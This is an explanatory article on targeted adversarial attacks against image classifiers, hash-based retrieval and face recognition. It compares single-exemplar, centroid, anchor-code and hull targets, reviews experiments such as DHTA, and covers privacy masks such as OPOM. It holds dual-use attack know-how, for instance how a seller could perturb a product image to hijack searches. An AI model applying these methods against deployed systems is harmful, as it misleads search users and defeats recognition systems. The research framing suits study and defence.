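# Point-to-set objectives for targeted adversarial attacks

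## What a targeted attack aims at

A targeted adversarial attack is a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model treat the input as a class or item of the attacker's choosing. In most of the research, the input is a photograph. For example, an altered photograph of a dog still looks like a dog to a person, but the model treats it as a cat. If the model is an image classifier, which sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, the attacker's obvious goal is to raise the score for "cat". Search engines, face-matching systems and models that link pictures with text often have no such score, so the attacker must first decide how to represent "cat" inside the model. The representation could come from one cat photograph, a whole collection, or some kind of average.

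### Embeddings, hash codes and similarity search

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers. The list from a late layer usually serves as the image's embedding, the vector that represents it in the model. In Caffenet, an image classifier from 2014, one such layer outputs 4,096 numbers. Training tends to place images with similar content close together, so the distance between two embeddings is a rough measure of how similar the images are. Some systems use Euclidean (straight-line) distance. Others use cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

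A similarity search rests on this. The search system computes an embedding for every item in its database in advance, computes another for the user's query, and returns the items in order of closeness. With millions of items the comparisons become expensive, so many systems shorten each embedding to a hash code, a string of K values that are each +1 or −1. In deep hashing a network f produces K numbers and the system keeps only their signs: h = sign(f(x)). The distance between two codes is then the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which they differ. The codes (+1, +1, −1, −1) and (+1, −1, −1, +1) differ in the second and fourth positions, so their Hamming distance is 2. The same figure comes out of the inner product, the sum of the position-by-position products, through the identity

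d(h, h′) = (K − h·h′) / 2.

Here the inner product is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, and (4 − 0)/2 = 2. Attackers prefer the second form because they can replace the abrupt sign function with a smooth curve and then calculate how each pixel affects the result.

### The budget, and who knows the model

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes adversarial examples as inputs that stay similar to the original sample but alter the model's prediction to suit the attacker. The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much the input may change. The most common rule is ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, meaning that no single colour value in the altered image x′ may differ from the original x by more than ε. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and a usual budget in current work is 16/255, or 16 levels. The attacker changes the image in small, repeated steps, each time calculating which way to adjust every pixel to bring the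 model's output nearer the goal, making the adjustment, and trimming any change that exceeds the budget.

Computing the nudges requires access to the model's internals. NIST calls an attack with full knowledge of the system white-box, and one with little or no knowledge black-box. A black-box attacker can often query the model and learn from its answers. Without any queries, the attacker can instead compute the altered image on a surrogate model, a different network they do have access to, and hope that it also works on the real one. When it does, the attack is said to transfer.

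Targeted attacks transfer between models much less readily than untargeted ones, which succeed if the model makes any mistake. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that untargeted examples transferred easily, while targeted ones almost never carried their intended label to another model unless they were computed on several surrogates at once. The gap has since narrowed but not closed. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Delving into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran published attacks under common settings. One method shuffles and rotates blocks of the image at each step. Its untargeted attacks, computed on the network ResNet-50, caused another network, VGG-16, to misclassify 96.8% of images. Its targeted attacks produced the chosen label for only 27.2%, even though they ran for 300 steps rather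 than 10. Both versions succeeded at least 99% of the time on ResNet-50 itself. A method that searches for the best combination of image transformations reached 80.5% for targeted attacks on VGG-16, but only 0.2% against a network trained to resist adversarial examples.

These percentages are attack success rates: the share of attacked inputs that produce the result the attacker wanted.

### Why a classifier supplies a target and a search engine does not

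An attacker targeting a classifier f picks the label y of the desired class and adjusts the input x′ to minimise the loss ℓ(f(x′), y). This loss is typically the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that f assigns to y. The attacker needs no pictures of cats to target the label "cat", because the classifier's output for that label already reflects what it learned from the cat pictures in its training data.

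Face recognition systems must recognise people who enrolled long after training ended, so engineers remove the final classifying layer and compare embeddings instead. This leaves a targeted attack with no class output to aim at. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, attacked systems of this type by pushing a face's embedding towards a stored template for another person, which was the mean embedding of up to 50 photographs. They were using a centroid as the target some years before anyone compared centroids with the alternatives. The choice was easy because the system checked new faces against that same template. An image search engine usually has many images of cats but no template for "cat".

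Models that place images and text in one shared embedding space add another difficulty, because users set the target by typing a class description or a query in their own words. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a dishonest seller who knows that shoppers will search for handbags but cannot know whether they will type "red leather handbag" or "lightweight canvas tote". The seller alters a product image in the database, whereas the earlier examples altered the query, but in both cases the attacker has to move one embedding close to targets they can only guess at.

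### Four targets for one dog

Suppose an attacker wants a photograph of a dog to retrieve cats. For simplicity, let each embedding be a single number. The database holds three cats, at 1, 3 and 8, and two dogs, at 9 and 11. The query dog is at 12. The cat at 8 is an outlier, perhaps because the cat is half hidden behind a sofa, and its embedding is close to those of the dogs.

The simplest plan is to choose one cat photograph and match its embedding. This is called a single-exemplar target, or point-to-point in some papers. If the attacker happens to choose the cat at 8, the altered dog image moves to 8. That cat is then its nearest neighbor, but two dogs are closer to it than any other cat.

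A set target, or point-to-set objective, uses a collection of cats and tries to bring the altered image close to all of them, for instance by reducing the average distance. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced this for hash-based search in *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval*. They illustrate the reason with a drawing much like the line above, in which a badly chosen exemplar gives a success rate of 33.3% and the set gives 100%. These figures are only illustrative, and the measured differences are smaller.

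The centroid is the mean of the embeddings in the set, here (1 + 3 + 8)/3 = 4. The outlier raises it from 2, the mean of the two ordinary cats, but no longer determines the result alone. The anchor code is a close counterpart for hash codes, taking the majority value at each position across the set's codes.

A learned prototype is a class representative produced by training that usually rewards closeness to the class's own members and distance from other classes. The mean of the cats is computed without the dogs, but a learned cat prototype might settle at 2 or lower on this line, because the dogs all lie on the other side.

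The example on the line leaves out the budget. If ε allows the dog's embedding to move by only 4 units, an attack aimed at the outlier and an attack aimed at the centroid both stop at 8, so the choice of target makes no difference. In embeddings with thousands of dimensions, the choice can matter because different targets lie in different directions, but a better target still helps only as far as the attack can move towards it.

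### Scoring a search: t-MAP

A search returns a ranked list, so scoring an attack only as a success or failure loses information. Bai and colleagues instead use targeted mean average precision (t-MAP). For each item of the attacker's class in the list, they compute the precision at that position, which is the share of items from the top down to that point that belong to the class. The average of these values is the score for that query, and t-MAP is the mean score over all queries.

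| Query | Ranking returned | Precision at each cat | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered dog, at 12 | dog, dog, cat, cat, cat | 1/3, 2/4, 3/5 | 0.48 |
| Aimed at the outlier, at 8 | cat, dog, dog, cat, cat | 1/1, 2/4, 3/5 | 0.70 |
| Aimed at the centroid, at 4 | cat, cat, cat, dog, dog | 1/1, 2/2, 3/3 | 1.00 |

For the second row the sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.1, and a third of that is 0.70.

In the first row, the unaltered dog scores 0.48 for "cat" because three of the five items are cats. Real collections show the same effect. In the experiments of Bai and colleagues, unaltered queries had a t-MAP between 1% and 4% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but between 36% and 39% on NUS-WIDE, where one photograph often carries several labels. A t-MAP of 80% is therefore a bigger achievement on ImageNet than on NUS-WIDE. The length of the list also affects t-MAP, and Bai and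 colleagues counted the top 1,000 results for ImageNet and the top 5,000 for NUS-WIDE.

### Where single-exemplar matching came from

The researchers who first matched embeddings wanted to imitate one particular image, and for that purpose a single exemplar is exactly the right target. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source image and a "guide" image of something else. They then looked for a picture I that stayed close to the source while its representation φ(I) at a chosen layer came as near as possible to the guide's:

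minimise ‖φ(I) − φ(guide)‖² subject to ‖I − source‖∞ < δ.

Their δ, which serves as ε, was usually 10 levels out of 255. The method needs a target image and a layer but no label, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out.

On 100 random pairs of ImageNet pictures, Caffenet never assigned the altered image the source's class, and in 95% of cases it assigned the guide's. Other networks assigned the guide's class in 97% to 100% of cases. The match extended beyond the class, since in 71 of the 100 Caffenet pairs the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours. The method even worked at several layers of networks with random, untrained weights, so the team suspected that the architecture was one of the causes.

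A success rate of 95% might suggest that one exemplar is enough, and for a classifier on a known model this is very nearly true. The altered image only has to land on the target class's side of the decision boundary, and any exemplar that the classifier labels correctly is already there. A search ranks images by closeness, so the altered image's position within the class also matters.

In *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019) applied the idea to image search to protect users' privacy. Someone who wants to know whether a private photograph appears in a search engine normally has to upload it. Their method instead alters a harmless "carrier", such as a picture of a flower, until its embedding matches that of the private photograph, such as one of a tower. Searching with the altered flower picture then returns the results that the tower photograph would have.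 The main loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, plus an optional penalty for changing the carrier. They mostly set that penalty to zero, so their attack had no strict budget in the sense used above.

They compared the altered flower's mean average precision with the real query's. When they computed and tested the attack on the network AlexNet, the flower's score came within 1.2 points of the real query's on all four test collections. But when they computed the attack jointly on AlexNet and ResNet18 and tested it on an unseen network, VGG16, the score on a collection of holiday photographs fell from 85.7 to 13.1.

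Bai and colleagues later used this method as their point-to-point baseline, with an exemplar drawn at random from the target class, but their goal was different. A user who is hiding a picture of a tower wants the results for that tower, even if the picture is unusual, while an attacker who wants "cats" has no particular interest in any one picture of a cat.

### Transfer and target generalisation

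The VGG16 result is a failure of transfer, because the model changed while the target stayed the same. The dog image that matches the outlier cat fails on the same model the attacker used to compute the attack. It matches its exemplar perfectly but does badly on the other cats. Target generalisation is success on the same model with members of the target class that the attack did not use.

Zhang and colleagues draw the same distinction, under the names transferability and generalizability, and give an example from text-to-image search. An image altered to match the phrase "A photo of an elephant" ranked first for that exact query but much lower for "A walking elephant", even though the network was the same. They measure generalisation as the average similarity between the altered image and all the targets that fit what the attacker knows. For the handbag seller, those targets would be every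 likely handbag query.

A set target should help with target generalisation because it spreads the aim over more of the class. The case for better transfer is weaker. A second model will embed the same cat photographs differently, and an outlier in one model may be ordinary in the other, so averaging over many photographs could reduce the effect of some of the surrogate's peculiarities. But the attacker still computes that average in the surrogate's embedding space, and if the second model arranges the whole class differently, a well-placed centroid may be no more useful there than a single photograph. To separate the two effects, an experiment has to test the altered images against unused members of the class while keeping the model fixed, then test the images again on a model that played no part in the attack.

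## What distance to a set means, and when it reduces to a single point

A set target requires a definition of the distance between one point and many. Write v for the embedding of the altered image, a₁, …, aₙ for the embeddings of the n target examples, and d for the distance between two embeddings. Three definitions are common:

- average distance: the mean of d(v, a₁), …, d(v, aₙ);
- nearest-member distance: the smallest of these values;
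- farthest-member distance: the largest of them.

The same three definitions appear in cluster analysis, where a program decides which groups of documents to merge. Schütze's *Hierarchical clustering* defines the similarity of two groups by their most similar pair, their least similar pair, or the average over all pairs. These definitions also apply when comparing an altered image to a set, because the image can be treated as a group with one member.

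The table shows how much the definition matters when the cats are at 1, 3 and 8. It gives each distance for four possible positions of the altered dog, with a column for the average of the squared distances.

| Altered image at | Average | Average squared | Nearest member | Farthest member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.33 | 9.67 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 8.67 | 1 | 4 |
| 4.5 | 2.83 | 8.92 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
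| 8 | 4.00 | 24.67 | 0 | 7 |

The average distance is lowest at 3, the average squared distance at 4 (the centroid), and the farthest-member distance at 4.5, halfway between the two outermost cats. The nearest-member distance is zero at every cat, including the outlier at 8.

Bai and colleagues' objective allows any of these definitions, but they chose the average because it was the most widely used. Most later work also uses the average. For three ways of comparing embeddings, the average depends on the set only through a single summary vector, so that vector can replace the set in the objective.

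### Average squared distance and the centroid

Let μ be the centroid of the set and σ² its variance, meaning the average squared distance of the members from μ. Then for any v,

(1/n) Σ ‖v − aᵢ‖² = ‖v − μ‖² + σ².

Zhang and colleagues use this as a lemma, and the proof takes a few lines. Write v − aᵢ as (v − μ) + (μ − aᵢ) and expand the square:

‖v − aᵢ‖² = ‖v − μ‖² + 2(v − μ)·(μ − aᵢ) + ‖μ − aᵢ‖².

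When we average over the members, the cross term vanishes because the members' deviations from their mean sum to zero, and the last term averages to σ².

Three points at 0, 0 and 10 have a mean of 3.33 and a variance of 22.2, which is the average squared distance from the mean to the points. From 0, the average squared distance is 33.3, which is the variance plus the squared distance from 0 to the mean (11.1). From 10, it is 66.7.

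The attacker controls v but not σ², which depends only on the target set. Minimising the average squared distance to the set is therefore the same as minimising the squared distance to the centroid. Both objectives have the gradient 2(v − μ), so an attack that follows either one makes the same change to every pixel at every step. This holds for any network and any budget, so an experiment that compared the two objectives on the same embeddings would run the same attack twice.

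By the same formula, if the attacker picks a single member at random and matches it perfectly, the expected squared distance to the centroid is σ², so the average squared distance to the whole set is 2σ², twice the minimum. In the example, the three possible choices give average squared distances of 33.3, 33.3 and 66.7, with a mean of 44.4.

### Average cosine similarity and the mean direction

If every embedding has length 1, the cosine similarity of two embeddings is their inner product, and inner products can be added before or after multiplying: v·a₁ + v·a₂ = v·(a₁ + a₂). Averaging over the set gives

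(1/n) Σ v·aᵢ = v·ā,

where ā is the mean of the normalised embeddings. Zhang and colleagues use this identity to turn a collection of possible search phrases into one direction. The shortcut is much older in document clustering, where Stanford NLP Group's *Group average agglomerative clustering* gives two conditions for it: the vectors must have length 1, and the similarity must be an inner product.

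The first condition is easy to violate by averaging the raw embeddings and normalising afterwards. Suppose two cats have the embeddings (10, 0) and (0, 1). Their raw mean is (5, 0.5), which points almost directly at the first cat, and an image whose embedding has that direction has an average cosine similarity of 0.55 to the pair. Normalising first gives a mean of (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the two directions, and an average similarity of 0.71.

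The highest possible average similarity is the length of ā, here 0.71, which an attack reaches by pointing v along ā. That length is 1 only if all the examples point the same way, and it shrinks as they spread out. An attack that perfectly matches a randomly chosen exemplar has an expected average similarity of ‖ā‖². For a class with ‖ā‖ = 0.95, the two values are 0.95 and 0.90, so averaging gains little. For a more scattered class with ‖ā‖ = 0.6, they are 0.60 and 0.36. An attacker who looks for the most central exemplar will give up less similarity than one who picks at random.

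For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so the cosine result is a special case of the squared-distance result.

### Average Hamming distance and the majority vote

When the set consists of hash codes, the summary vector must also be a hash code. Bai and colleagues proved that the majority-vote anchor code has the smallest possible average Hamming distance to the set.

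The proof compares the anchor code with any other code h, position by position. Where the two codes agree, they have the same number of mismatches with the set. Where they differ, the anchor code has the majority value and h has the minority value, so the anchor code has no more mismatches than h. The total number of mismatches for h therefore cannot be lower than the total for the anchor code.

If a vote is tied, both values are equally good, and Bai and colleagues choose +1. They used only sets with an odd number of codes, from 1 to 13, so they never had a tie.

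For the three codes +++−, ++−+ and +−++, the anchor code is ++++, because plus signs are the majority in every position. It differs from each member in one position, so its average distance to the set is 1. Each member differs from the other two in two positions, so its average distance to the set, counting itself, is 1.33. The best target is therefore a code that belongs to no member of the class. Centroids usually don't match any member either. The mean of several embeddings is not the embedding of an average photograph, and there may be no photograph that produces it.

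So for squared distance and cosine similarity, targeting a set is equivalent to targeting its centroid. When a study using either measure reports that a set target beat a single exemplar, the gain comes from averaging, and an attack aimed at the mean would have done equally well. For Hamming distance the equivalence is only partial, because the anchor code drops some of the information in the votes.

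### Close votes and limited budgets

Bai and colleagues' theorem describes the best code when the attacker can choose any code at all. A real attacker has a budget and may not be able to flip every bit. Averaging the identity d(h, hᵢ) = (K − h·hᵢ)/2 over the set gives

average distance = K/2 − (h·m)/2,

where m is the mean code, the position-by-position average of the members' codes. For the three codes above, m = (1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Each entry is the margin of the vote at that position, with 1 for a unanimous vote and values near 0 for a close one. Flipping a bit from the minority value to the majority value lowers the average distance by exactly the size of the margin.

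The anchor code is m with every entry rounded to +1 or −1. An attack that minimizes the distance to the anchor code gains equally from matching any bit, whether the vote on that bit was unanimous or close. Suppose an image starts at −−−− and the attacker can reach only some of the codes below.

| Code reached | Distance to the anchor code | Average distance to the set |
|---|---|---|
| −−−− | 4 | 3.00 |
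| +−−− | 3 | 2.00 |
| −++− | 2 | 2.33 |
| ++++ | 0 | 1.00 |

If the budget allows flipping either the first bit alone or the two middle bits, an attacker who aims at the anchor code will flip the middle two, while one who aims at the set's average will flip the first, on which all three members agree. If the budget allows every bit to change, both objectives lead to ++++.

Bai and colleagues' attack uses the equal weights. It maximises the inner product of the anchor code with the image's own code, smoothed by the hyperbolic tangent. Replacing the anchor code with m would restore the margins without extra work, since the attacker has already counted the votes. The benefit is likely to be largest at small budgets. In the hashing experiments, Bai and colleagues tripled their t-MAP on ImageNet by raising ε from 0.01 to 0.03 on their scale, but gained almost nothing between 0.04 and 0.05, which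 suggests that the budget was no longer limiting the attack by then.

### Plain Euclidean distance

When the distances are not squared, the point with the lowest average distance to the set is the geometric median, which can differ from the centroid. For the points 0, 0 and 10, the geometric median is 0, and the average distance from it is 3.33, compared with 4.44 from the centroid.

The two centres differ because squared distance makes each member pull on the centre in proportion to how far away it is, while plain distance makes all members pull equally. An attacker who moved the outlier from 10 to 1,000 would therefore shift the mean from 3.3 to 333 but leave the median at 0. The geometric median stays within bounds as long as fewer than half of the points are corrupt. It has no closed formula, but it can be approximated by repeatedly averaging the points, each time giving less weight to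 those far from the current estimate.

The median is where the attack would finish with an unlimited budget, so plain distance may not help with messy target sets when the budget is small. Far from the set, the average plain distance behaves almost exactly like the distance to the centroid. Suppose two members are at (0, 0), one is at (0, 10), and the altered image starts at (100, 0). The median is at height 0 and the centroid is at height 3.33. A straight line in the direction that reduces the average plain distance fastest reaches x = 0 at height 3.32. The path bends towards the median only when the image gets close to the members, and an attack with a small budget may never get that close.

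The centres are also never more than σ apart, so for a compact set it hardly matters which one the attacker uses. To keep altered images from standing out to anomaly detectors, Zhang and colleagues include in their loss the average plain distance to a set of ordinary images, though the theorem that motivates this term uses squared distance.

### Classes with an empty middle

All of these averages assume that the middle of the class is a good target. Suppose the class "crane" has two photographs of birds at 0 and 1 and two of construction machines at 9 and 10. The mean is 5, and the nearest cranes are 4 units away. If the database also has giraffes at 4, 5 and 6, an image at the mean will retrieve all three giraffes before any crane. Scored the same way as the cat searches, that image gets 0.43. An image that matches the bird at 1 gets 0.77, because it retrieves both birds first. For this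 class, any exemplar scores higher than the centroid.

The average squared distance does not reveal this, because it is lower at the mean, among the giraffes (20.5), than at the bird (36.5). The geometric median does not solve the problem either, since every point from 1 to 9 has the same average distance of 4.5.

Nearest-member distance avoids the gap. It has no single representative because every member is a perfect solution, so the attack moves toward whichever is closest. A query that starts at 12 would go to the machine at 10 and also score 0.77, after moving only 2 units instead of the 7 needed to reach the mean. But this rule fails for the cats at 1, 3 and 8. An attack starting from the dog at 12 would move toward the cat at 8, which is an outlier and the worst exemplar in the set. Nearest-member distance suits classes made of several solid clusters and is risky when the member closest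 to the starting point is an outlier. A compromise between this and aiming at the mean is to split the set into clusters and aim at the centre of one of them.

Farthest-member distance has the opposite problem, because one extreme example can determine the result. It suits an attacker who must get close to every member, for example when every listed search phrase has to return the altered image.

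### How many examples a centroid needs

An attacker seldom has the whole class and must estimate the centroid from n examples. If these are independent random draws from a class with mean μ and variance σ², the expected squared error of their average is

E‖āₙ − μ‖² = σ²/n,

where āₙ is the average of the n embeddings. The deviations of independent examples are as likely to cancel as to reinforce each other, so their cross terms average to zero and only the n individual variances remain, each divided by n².

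Adding this to the squared-distance formula gives σ² + σ²/n as the expected average squared distance from the estimated centroid to the whole class. The first term is unavoidable, and the second comes from estimating the centroid from only n examples. With one example, the second term is σ², as with the random exemplar. Three examples remove two-thirds of it, nine remove 89% and a hundred remove 99%. The second and third examples should therefore help most, and those beyond the first dozen or so should add little. Bai and colleagues' hashing results roughly fit this pattern, with a marked drop in t-MAP when the set shrinks to one example. However, the formula predicts distances, and a search score can jump or stay flat as the distance falls, depending on where the other classes lie.

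Majority votes become more reliable in a similar way as examples are added. Suppose 80% of a class has +1 at some position. A single example is wrong 20% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 10% of the time, and the majority of nine is wrong 2% of the time. If the true split is 55 to 45, the majority of nine is still wrong 38% of the time. These mistakes have little effect, because a wrong bit raises the average distance by the difference between the two shares, which is 0.1 here and 0.6 for the 80% position.

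Real sets can be less useful than the formula suggests for two reasons. Nine frames from one video are not independent, and may be little more useful than one photograph. The examples may also come from the wrong distribution. For instance, a seller who invents twenty handbag queries samples their own vocabulary rather than the shoppers'. Zhang and colleagues model this mismatch as a bias b, the difference between the mean of what the attacker samples and the mean of the real targets. The expected squared error becomes σ²/n + ‖b‖², and more examples shrink only the first term. Their attack improved with the number of examples and then levelled off, as this predicts. If ‖b‖² is a tenth of σ², the bias is the larger error beyond ten examples, and better examples help more than additional ones.

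### Distance to a hull

A hull fills in the gaps between the examples and treats the whole region as the class. Cevikalp and Triggs, in *Face Recognition Based on Image Sets*, represented each person by such a region, built from many photographs, and compared two people by the distance between the closest points of their regions. Every point in a hull is a mixture of the examples,

α₁a₁ + … + αₙaₙ, with α₁ + … + αₙ = 1.

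In a convex hull, the weights α cannot be negative, so two points span the segment between them and three span a triangle. An affine hull also allows negative weights, so two points span a line and three span a plane. The distance from v to a hull is the distance from v to the hull's closest point. For an affine hull, this is the length of the part of v − μ perpendicular to every direction in which the examples vary.

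Cevikalp and Triggs also put lower and upper limits on the weights, which produces a family of regions ranging from the centroid to the affine hull. Limits of 0 and 1 give the convex hull, and no limits give the affine hull. Lowering the upper limit below 1 shrinks the region inside the convex hull. When the upper limit reaches 1/n, every weight must equal 1/n, which leaves only the centroid.

Neither hull represents a class accurately. Cevikalp and Triggs called the affine hull rather loose. The convex hull is too tight in high dimensions, where a few photographs can span only a small part of the region that a person's face occupies. The two hulls performed similarly in Cevikalp and Triggs's tests on videos of 20 people. Of 39 test videos, the basic affine version identified 38 correctly and the convex version 37. After they contaminated each set with one image of every other person, the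 figures fell to 34 and 32.

Convex hulls also have the problem shown by the cranes. The hull of the four photographs covers everything from 0 to 10, including the giraffes, so an image at 5 has a distance of zero. *Matching Image Sets via Adaptive Multi Convex Hull* (2014) describes the same problem in sets of face images, where mixing very different photographs can create strong artificial features, and addresses it by using several smaller hulls.

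The convex hull of the known search phrases is more useful to an attacker as a guarantee of similarity to unknown phrases than as a target. Zhang and colleagues show that if an altered image has a cosine similarity of at least B to every known phrase, and an unknown phrase lies at distance h from the hull, then the image's similarity to the unknown phrase is at least B − h. The reason is that similarity to a mixture of phrases is the same mixture of the individual similarities, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them. The theorem also covers h = 0, but with normalised embeddings this happens only when the new phrase has the same embedding as a known one. Vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere and all mixtures of different ones lie inside it, so any other new phrase is outside the hull. If two known phrases are 60 degrees apart and the new one is exactly between them, h is 0.13.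 The guarantee depends on B, the worst similarity in the set, while their attack improves the average. The guarantee is therefore strongest when the known phrases are close together and the attack does well on all of them.

### Pushing away from a set: OPOM

Face privacy reverses the sign of the objective. OPOM, short for "one person one mask", computes a single small perturbation that a user can add to all of their photographs, so that face recognition systems stop matching them to their identity. *Enhancing Generalization of Invisible Facial Privacy Cloak via Gradient Accumulation* (2024), a follow-up, writes the goal as

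D(f(Xᵢ + Δ), S) > t, with ‖Δ‖ₚ ≤ ε,

where Xᵢ is one of the user's photographs, Δ is the mask, f(Xᵢ + Δ) is the embedding of the masked photograph, S is the region that represents the user, and t is the distance beyond which the system no longer accepts a match. The subscript p marks the choice of rule for measuring the mask's size. The mask has to work on photographs that did not exist when the user computed it, and the user may supply only a few for training. OPOM therefore compares three models of S, namely the centroid, the convex hull and the affine hull, to get as much as possible out of those few.

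Which distance is the stricter requirement depends on whether the objective is to minimize or maximize it. An attacker who wants to get close to a class can satisfy nearest-member distance by matching any stray example. A user who wants to get away needs the nearest distance to be large, because one close photograph in the system's gallery may be enough for a match. A large average distance is not sufficient, since the image at 8 in the first table has the highest average distance to the cats but coincides with one of them.

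Hull distance meets this need. Every training photograph belongs to the hull, so the distance to the hull is never greater than the distance to any of them. If a masked image is more than t away from the hull, it is more than t away from every photograph used to build it and from every mixture of them. Hull distance takes extra computation, since finding the closest mixture requires solving a separate least-squares problem.

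A hull that is too large wastes the perturbation budget. Suppose a user's two photographs have embeddings (0, 0) and (1, 0), and a mask moves one of them to (10, 1). The result is 9.1 from the nearer photograph and equally far from the convex hull, but only 1 from the affine hull, which is the line through both points. Under the affine model, movement along the line adds no distance, so the attack has to move the embedding in other directions. *AdvCloak* (2023), which uses the same three models of an identity, similarly objects that parts of an affine hull may not be features of the person, which harms the mask. Both follow-ups describe the convex hull as a much tighter fit.

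How well a mask works on other systems depends on more than the choice of region. *Personalized Privacy Protection Mask Against Unauthorized Facial Recognition* (2024) introduced Chameleon, which also makes one mask per person, and computed its masks on two surrogate models chosen for their diversity. The masks protected every photograph on those two models. They also caused more than 90% of photographs to match someone else on six other models, which were trained on different data or built differently.

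## The first comparison: attacks on hash-based image and video search

Bai and colleagues tested the set target on two image collections and two video collections, all searched by hash code. Their attack, DHTA (deep hashing targeted attack), draws nine examples of the target class at random and moves the query's hash code towards their anchor code.

The single-exemplar baseline is the same program with one example instead of nine, since a majority vote over one code returns that code. The loss, the budget and the number of steps stay the same, so any difference in the results comes from the target. The vote happens once, before the attack changes any pixels, so the extra examples add almost nothing to the running time.

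### A smooth stand-in for the sign function

The sign function gives the attack no gradient to follow. It returns +1 whether the network's output is 0.1 or 5, so a tiny change in the pixels almost never flips a bit. *HashNet* (Cao, Long and colleagues, 2017) addressed the same problem in training hashing networks by replacing sign(z) with tanh(βz), an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from −1 to +1, and increasing β in stages until the curve was practically a step.

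DHTA uses the same curve, with α in place of β:

minimise −(1/K) hₐ · tanh(α f(x′)) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here hₐ is the anchor code and f(x′) is the vector of K numbers that the network outputs before rounding. The loss approaches its minimum of −1 as every bit gets closer to its value in the anchor code.

Suppose the anchor code has +1 at some position and the network outputs −5 there. The slope of the curve is α(1 − tanh²(αz)). With α = 1, the slope at −5 is about 0.0002, so the attack gets almost no gradient for correcting this bit. With α = 0.1, the slope is 0.08, more than 400 times as steep. But a small α also makes the curve close to a straight line, so pushing a correct bit further from zero improves the objective nearly as much as moving a wrong bit towards zero.

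Bai and colleagues kept α at 0.1 for the first 1,000 steps on images, then raised it in five stages to 1 over the next 1,000. The second 1,000 steps seem to have improved the attack. With 32-bit codes on ImageNet, t-MAP was 68.3% after 500 steps, 68.4% after 1,000 and 77.8% after 2,000.

### The experiments

The ImageNet test used 100 classes and about 130,000 images, and the NUS-WIDE test used the 20 most common labels. JHMDB and UCF-101 contain short videos of human actions. JHMDB has 928 clips in 21 classes, and UCF-101 has 13,320 clips in 101 classes. For images, the attacked model was VGG-11 with a hashing layer in place of its final classification layer. For videos, AlexNet processed the frames and an LSTM combined the results over time.

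Bai and colleagues took 100 queries from each collection and gave each one a random target class other than its own. The attack could change each colour value by at most 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 levels out of 255. The typical change on ImageNet was smaller, around 2 levels. The video attacks ran for only 500 steps, with α fixed at 0.1.

The table gives the results for 64-bit codes, in percent. The last column is the ordinary mean average precision (MAP) for unaltered queries, scored on their own class. It shows how well the search works without an attack.

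| Collection | Unaltered query, t-MAP | Single exemplar, t-MAP | Set of nine, t-MAP | Gain from the set | Unaltered query, own class (MAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.98 | 65.61 | 82.10 | 16.49 | 70.11 |
| NUS-WIDE | 38.69 | 81.28 | 88.84 | 7.56 | 81.62 |
| JHMDB | 6.89 | 44.38 | 66.06 | 21.68 | 45.50 |
| UCF-101 | 1.86 | 51.88 | 67.83 | 15.95 | 56.79 |

The set target gave the best results on every collection and at every code length from 16 to 64 bits. It was also faster, reaching 72.4% on ImageNet after 100 steps, which is more than the single exemplar reached after 2,000. Random noise of the same size had no effect.

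The choice of target hardly matters to an attacker who only wants to remove the correct results. On ImageNet, the attacked queries' score for their own class fell from 70.1% to 3.9% with a single exemplar and to 1.7% with the set. An untargeted attack, designed only to spoil the search, lowered it to 2.3%. The two kinds of target differ in how well the attacked query then retrieves images from the target class.

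Bai and colleagues also tried matching one target image at the layer just before the hashing layer, and got 33.1% on ImageNet. They concluded that hash codes make better targets than the earlier features. But that attack differs from DHTA in both the layer and the number of examples, so it is fairer to compare it with the single-exemplar column. In that comparison, the hash code does much better on ImageNet (65.6%), but the earlier layer does better on JHMDB (57.5% against 44.4%).

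### Why an attacked query can beat an ordinary one

With the set target, attacked queries retrieved the target class better than unaltered queries retrieved their own class, by 20 points on JHMDB. Bai and colleagues took this as a sign that the hashing model's quality does not limit the attack, at least to some extent.

The single-exemplar column, which is within 5 points of the last column in all four rows, suggests why. An image that matches a random cat's hash code gets the results that cat would get as a query, and an ordinary cat query is also more or less a random cat. The single-exemplar attack therefore does about as well as an ordinary search. The set target does better because the anchor code is more typical of the class than most of its members are.

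For example, a class might have 64-bit codes in which 80% of the members agree on each bit, independently of the other bits. Two random members then disagree on a given bit with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so they differ in about 20.5 positions on average. The anchor code of nine members differs from a random member's code in only about 13.6 positions. A query with the anchor code is therefore much closer to the class than a typical photograph from that class is.

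Search engineers have used the same effect for years in a technique called query expansion. The survey *SIFT Meets CNN* (2016) describes the basic version, which averages the features of the top-ranked results and searches again with the average. According to *End-to-end Learning of Deep Visual Representations for Image Retrieval* (2016), which includes the original query in the average, the technique typically improves accuracy by a large margin. Query expansion assumes that the top results are correct, whereas DHTA starts with nine examples whose labels are known. An ordinary user with nine labelled cat photographs could run the same vote and get the same benefit, so the table is partly comparing searches that use nine examples with searches that use only one.

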